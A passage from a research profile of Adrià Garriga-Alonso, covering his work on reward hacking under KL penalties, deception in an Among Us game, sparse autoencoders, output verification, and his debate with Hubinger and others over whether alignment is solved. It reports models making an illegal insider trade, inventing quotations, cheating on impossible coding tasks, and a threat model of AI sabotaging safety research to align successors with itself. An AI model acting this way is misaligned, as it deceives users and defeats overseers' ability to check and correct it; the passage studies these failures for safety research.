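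That paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes mistakes, so the language model may learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers. Developers usually add a penalty based on how far the language model strays from the original model, as measured by KL divergence.

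Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when this penalty is enough. They wrote the reward as U = V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞.

The paper proves that when the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential, some models can get an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than it.

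For example, suppose some useless answers get a reward of 10,000, and the original model gives one of them one time in ten million. A new model that gives one of them one time in a thousand gains about 10 points on average, with a divergence below 0.01. If the probability of a reward x instead fell off as e^(−x), the original model would give such answers with probability e^(−10,000). The same gain would then require a divergence of about 10, so the penalty would be a substantial obstacle.

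If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the model arbitrarily useful. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent in practice. They tested two open reward models and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. They also noted that training does not necessarily reach one of the bad solutions, and that a bounded reward rules them out. They proved that the penalty has a weakness, but did not find it causing failures in real systems.

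### A game for measuring deception

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested deception in language models by having them play a text version of the game of the same name. A few players are secretly impostors, who try to eliminate the others, the crewmates, without being voted out. Impostors have a reason to deceive but can choose how, whereas many other tests tell a model to lie or put it in a situation with one obvious lie to tell.

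Across 18 models, those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at spotting deception. Probes trained on a separate dataset, in which models had been told to pretend to be dishonest, reached an AUROC above 95% on statements from the game, meaning that they scored a random deceptive statement higher than a random honest one more than 95% of the time. Two features from sparse autoencoders also detected deception well, but changing them did not make the model lie less.

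Later research suggests some caution about the probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reused the game to collect examples and found that crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had to instruct models to produce crewmate lies. A probe could therefore do well in ordinary games by recognising impostors rather than lies. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites another study of the game in which models deceived mostly by equivocating rather than by stating outright falsehoods. A probe for false statements could miss much of this deception.

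### How correlated concepts corrupt sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a fixed number of units, called latents, each with its own direction meant to represent one concept. Training rewards the SAE for reconstructing the original activations accurately while using few latents at a time.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that this can produce the wrong concepts. For example, suppose an SAE has one latent and two concepts to represent, "animal" and "dog". "Dog" is active only when "animal" is, and in 20% of those cases. The latent should represent "animal" alone, but then the reconstruction misses "dog" in a fifth of the cases where "animal" is active, giving an average squared error of 0.20 across them. Adding 0.2 of the "dog" direction lowers the error to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, so training favours a latent that mixes the two concepts.

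The same thing can happen when two concepts are merely correlated. If they tend not to occur together, the latent picks up a negative amount of the second one. This only happens when there are more concepts than latents, which is almost certainly true of language models.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent should shift along the new one's direction. They found such shifts in SAEs of every size they tested on the language model Gemma-2-2b, up to 65,536 latents, and the shifts were much larger in small SAEs. Making an SAE larger reduces hedging but worsens absorption, another fault in which a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. They suspected that hedging helps explain why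 SAEs often do worse than simple probes, but did not prove it.

### Is it too early to give up on sparse autoencoders?

By late 2025 many researchers had lost faith in SAEs, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved on to other methods. Garriga-Alonso called this an overcorrection in a November 2025 post, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. He argued that SAEs already find many interpretable concepts and are the best attempt so far to break down what a language model represents. He thought fully understanding these models would require finding such concepts, and that better engineering could still improve the method a great deal.

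He acknowledged that SAEs reconstruct only about 80% of the variance in activations, and wrote that they "did not help me at all" in his own interpretability research. He explained in a footnote that he had worked on small recurrent networks, where manual analysis was possible and gave better results. In the Sokoban network, single channels already had readable meanings. He considered manual analysis too laborious for large language models, so his experience is weak evidence about whether SAEs are useful there.

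Tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) weakened his claim that SAEs already work reasonably well. The tests compared normal SAEs with versions whose directions stayed close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They scored slightly better on changing one fact in a model's output while leaving others alone (0.73 against 0.72).

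These baselines were partly learned, however. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which allows a component of up to 0.6 along a learned direction. When the researchers froze the directions, the SAEs explained 58% of the variance instead of 85% and were clearly worse at changing facts.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known concepts. In the more realistic of two settings, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts while explaining about 71% of the variance, and the fourth recovered 43%. The authors presented their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a reason to abandon them.

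In the post, Garriga-Alonso had cited SAEBench, a standard set of tests, as evidence that SAEs capture simple concepts. But Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that two SAEBench measures were too unreliable to use. Even the most reliable measure he tested distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

Garriga-Alonso's claim that SAEs could become much better remains open. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a way to test it. It generates large artificial datasets in which the true concepts are known and can be correlated or nested, as they probably are in language models. The data are designed to fit the assumptions behind SAEs, so an SAE that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model.

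## Leaving FAR.AI and the case that alignment is going well, from late 2025

While at FAR.AI, Garriga-Alonso expected AI to go badly unless something changed. On his undated Future of Life Institute page, he wrote that AI would probably surpass people at research and persuasion within a few decades. He thought such an AI would understand human values, but that nobody knew how to make it pursue them, and that existing methods might leave it with other goals that would surface as it became more capable. If that stayed the same, he thought, humanity would probably lose control of its future after a few generations of AI systems developing better ones.

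In November 2025 he argued, in a post called *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, that AI systems largely do what their developers intend and that the tools developers already have will probably be enough. He quit FAR.AI the next month. In spring 2026, Transformer, a news site about AI, published an article by Lynette Bye in which he said there was "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control.

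The post's title is stronger than his position. He said he was "fairly convinced" but not fully, and he did not think alignment would take care of itself. In a comment to a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, he wrote that its staff should keep going and that things would be terrible if everyone stopped. He thought other people could now turn to other problems, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism and the danger of one person gaining permanent power.

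### The argument

His case starts from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of human text. The model absorbs human values from what people write, whereas a program that learns only by trial and error in a simulated game has no obvious way to pick them up. His earlier statement had granted that a capable AI would understand human values, and he now added that it is easy to get a model to act on them. He pointed to constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles, and reasoned that this method could work so well only if the model already had a detailed concept of goodness.

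He then discussed evidence that models deceive people. In a test by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, a model acting as a stock trader received a tip about a merger and made an illegal trade. Garriga-Alonso read the messages from its human colleagues as a hint that they wanted the trade without having to ask for it. The rate of such behaviour rose to nearly 100% when the prompt strongly encouraged it and fell to nearly 0% when the prompt strongly discouraged it. He also cited an experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who used lie-detecting probes to set the reward during training and cut the rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

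Reward hacking had turned out rarer than he expected, and he thought each new release had less of it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and he argued that they were not capable enough to hide a plan in it unless training taught them to. He also argued that nobody had seen a model scheming to take over the world. Their training data is already full of stories about AI takeovers, so he saw no reason for such thoughts to suddenly appear in later models.

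He extended this to future systems with a kind of induction. If model N is aligned and model N+1 is only slightly more capable, N can help people supervise N+1. For most of its training, N+1 is less capable than N, so developers can settle its values early. He admitted that this is too simple, because the process could be unstable, but he expected it to hold. He also expected developers to have time to correct mistakes. New models take a lot of capital to build and improve gradually, so no single one would gain a decisive lead, and people could learn from each failure before building the next model.

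### Invented quotations and impossible tasks

Garriga-Alonso also posted the piece on LessWrong, where one reader objected that models lied to him every day. The reader had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned PDF, and it made them up, then made up more after he insisted on real ones. He was bothered that the fake quotations looked exactly like what he had hoped to find.

Garriga-Alonso tried the same request. On a free account, the model replied that it could not read the file. On a paid account, it correctly quoted a short passage from the document, apparently from memory, and did not disclose that it could not read the file until the next request. He attributed this to unreliability rather than deliberate deception. But he granted that such inventions are dishonest in a way, that they may be hard to remove, and that the example had shifted his view a little.

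Another reader cited Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5. On impossible programming tasks, the model cheated 35% of the time, even though the prompt told it to point out infeasible tasks and not to write code tailored to the tests. This is a bigger problem for his argument than the invented quotations, because he had explained the illegal trade by the lack of a clear instruction, and here the instruction was clear. His general answer on such behaviour was that misbehaviour had gone down since OpenAI's o1 model, even as developers greatly increased reinforcement learning. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the model still cheated after being told not to.

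He changed his mind about a footnote defending insider trading. After a commenter pointed out that insider trading lets people profit from damaging their own company, he added that the footnote was naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post". In the comments, he described the post's possible fault as one of tone and did not withdraw its thesis. By mid-December, his MATS page stated the thesis more firmly, saying that alignment was solved for models in the current paradigm.

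### Supervising models that are smarter than people

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, published the most detailed case on the other side, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He agreed that most current models are pretty well aligned, and said he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human. He wrote the piece for colleagues, not as an answer to Garriga-Alonso, but the two argued at length in the comments.

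Hubinger accepted that a single new model was unlikely to be able to take over the world. But he worried that a misaligned model working on safety research could sabotage the research, align its successor with itself instead of with people, and leave the takeover to a later model. Garriga-Alonso's induction would then fail at one step, and every later model would inherit the fault. The sabotage might be as simple as flipping a sign in an experiment, which takes so little thought that it might not appear in the model's written reasoning. Garriga-Alonso expected sabotage to show up there or in deception probes, and he listed this among the assumptions that would count against his view if they turned out to be false.

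They also disagreed about how large the step is from one model to the next. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has found that this length grows exponentially. If it doubles from one hour to two and then to four, the gap between successive models also doubles, from one hour to two. Hubinger concluded that supervising the next model would keep getting harder. Garriga-Alonso counted each doubling as an equal step, comparing intelligence to loudness, which people perceive on a logarithmic scale. Neither scale directly measures whether the older model can catch the newer one's mistakes.

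For evidence on that, Garriga-Alonso relied on an experiment called sandwiching, in which people with little expertise used a language model they could not fully trust. In one part, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the model had the full text. People and model together did better than either alone. A commenter who had worked on a follow-up study thought this was because the model had read everything but the people understood the passages better. A model that is better at everything would leave people with little to add. Garriga-Alonso still found the results encouraging, though he accepted that the approach could stop working. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to catch alignment problems, Garriga-Alonso conceded that this should reduce confidence in his own view.

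Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, agreed with Garriga-Alonso that developers can improve safeguards step by step as models improve. But Leike also told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode", because models weren't really superhuman yet. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he reported little progress on supervising "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, although his team had spent a good part of 2025 on it. Similarly, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a co-author of Garriga-Alonso's on causal scrubbing, said that using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but he thought many methods would break down once models were far beyond human ability. Garriga-Alonso answers that developers will get there in small steps, each supervised by the previous model. That only helps if every step succeeds, which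 Hubinger doubted.

### Evidence from 2026

OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. This supports Garriga-Alonso's claim that developers can catch failures and try again, but it counts against his impression that further training just makes models better at following their developers' intent.

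Research by Anthropic gives some support to the idea that models can help align other models. In it, AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. Their best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and did better than ideas from experienced researchers. But people had already identified these failures and could measure them, whereas Hubinger and Leike are most worried about failures that people can't recognise.

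Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) may be right that, overall, more capable models are also better aligned by several measures, but that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. In September, a reader commented on Garriga-Alonso's post that it had "not aged well". Garriga-Alonso does not appear to have replied.

### Research as an independent

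In the latest listing of his affiliation, from April 2026, MATS described him as independent and gave his focus as AI welfare, scalable oversight (supervising AI that is hard for people to check), and compute and hardware.

His research plans are more cautious than the title of his post. On his MATS page, he treats the alignment of future models as an open problem and acknowledges that the strongest reasons for doubt concern models trained heavily by reinforcement learning on outcomes. He also expects future models to keep updating their weights after release (continual learning), so checks before release will not catch everything.

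He therefore wants to rehearse that kind of training now. One proposed project uses a broken programming environment that gives a high reward whenever no tests fail, even if the program is bad. The model would partly control which examples it trains on. If its values are good, it might refuse to learn from examples that reward cheating, or it might choose whatever brings the most reward. Garriga-Alonso's best guess is that models need practice making such choices, and regular prompts to reflect on what they are learning, for their values to survive continual learning. The plan depends on getting those values right early, because a model with bad values and control over its training data could use that control to preserve them.

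If developers can reliably make friendly AI, he expects the main danger to be conflict between groups of people and their AI systems. He wants tools that would help rivals cooperate without having to trust each other. For example, one model might read another's activations to detect lies. He suggests trying this in Among Us, the deception game from his earlier work, and checking whether the model being read can learn to fool the one reading it. Another project, in interpretability, is to find a way to train probes that recover the concepts he and his colleagues identified by hand in the Sokoban network.

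He planned to take two MATS scholars and work with them as one small team. He looks for people who can come up with several explanations for a result and quickly run experiments to tell them apart. They also need to program well enough to improve code written by AI. He advises people who want to do a lot of theory to look elsewhere.

### Checking which model is running

One of his tools for trust already partly exists. A company that runs a model for others could secretly quantize it (store its numbers less precisely) to save money, or could have a bug that nobody has noticed. Rerunning a prompt doesn't reliably reveal either problem, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

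*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that tolerates these differences. Garriga-Alonso, affiliated with FAR.AI on the paper, was the fifth of six authors. Most of the work took place while four of the others were at MATS.

A language model gives every possible next token a score. A common way to choose among them is to add random noise to each score and take the highest total. The noise comes from a random number generator, so two computers that start it from the same seed get the same noise. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model over the provider's text and calculates, for each token,

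δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[p] + T·g[p]).

Here ℓ is the score, g is the noise and T is the temperature, which sets how random the output is. The verifier would have chosen token v, and the provider delivered token p. If the tokens are the same, δ is zero.

Suppose T is 1. "Cat" has a score of 5.00 and noise of 2.30, and "dog" has a score of 6.10 and noise of 1.18. The totals are 7.30 and 7.28, so the verifier would choose "cat". If the provider delivered "dog", δ is only 0.02, which could be a rounding difference. If it delivered "fish", with a total of 5.10, δ is 2.20, which is much more suspicious. The verifier caps extreme values, averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

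The team tested this on three open models. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens. Detecting milder compression, applied only to the model's stored record of earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method still worked when a cheating provider adjusted the temperature to compensate, while a simpler check based on how probable the text is under the trusted model failed.

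It had more trouble with the largest model when honest providers used different kinds of chips. In that case, it could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, but giving more weight to rare, large differences solved this.

A second version compares compressed activations instead of tokens. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens and required 25–75% less data than existing methods of that kind. However, it cannot show that the model wrote the text, because a dishonest provider could write anything, run it through the correct model and hand over the matching activations.

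Both versions require the verifier to have the model's weights. That works for open models and for companies checking their own servers, but rivals with secret models would have to let someone else hold a copy. The token version also requires the provider's seed. Without the seed, customers can still spot-check responses at temperature zero, where there is no noise, but a provider could cheat on all other requests.

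Garriga-Alonso has since proposed avoiding the statistics. He thinks software could make a model's calculations exactly repeatable while still running at about 80% of the speed of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A verifier using the same software could then check whether the outputs are identical.
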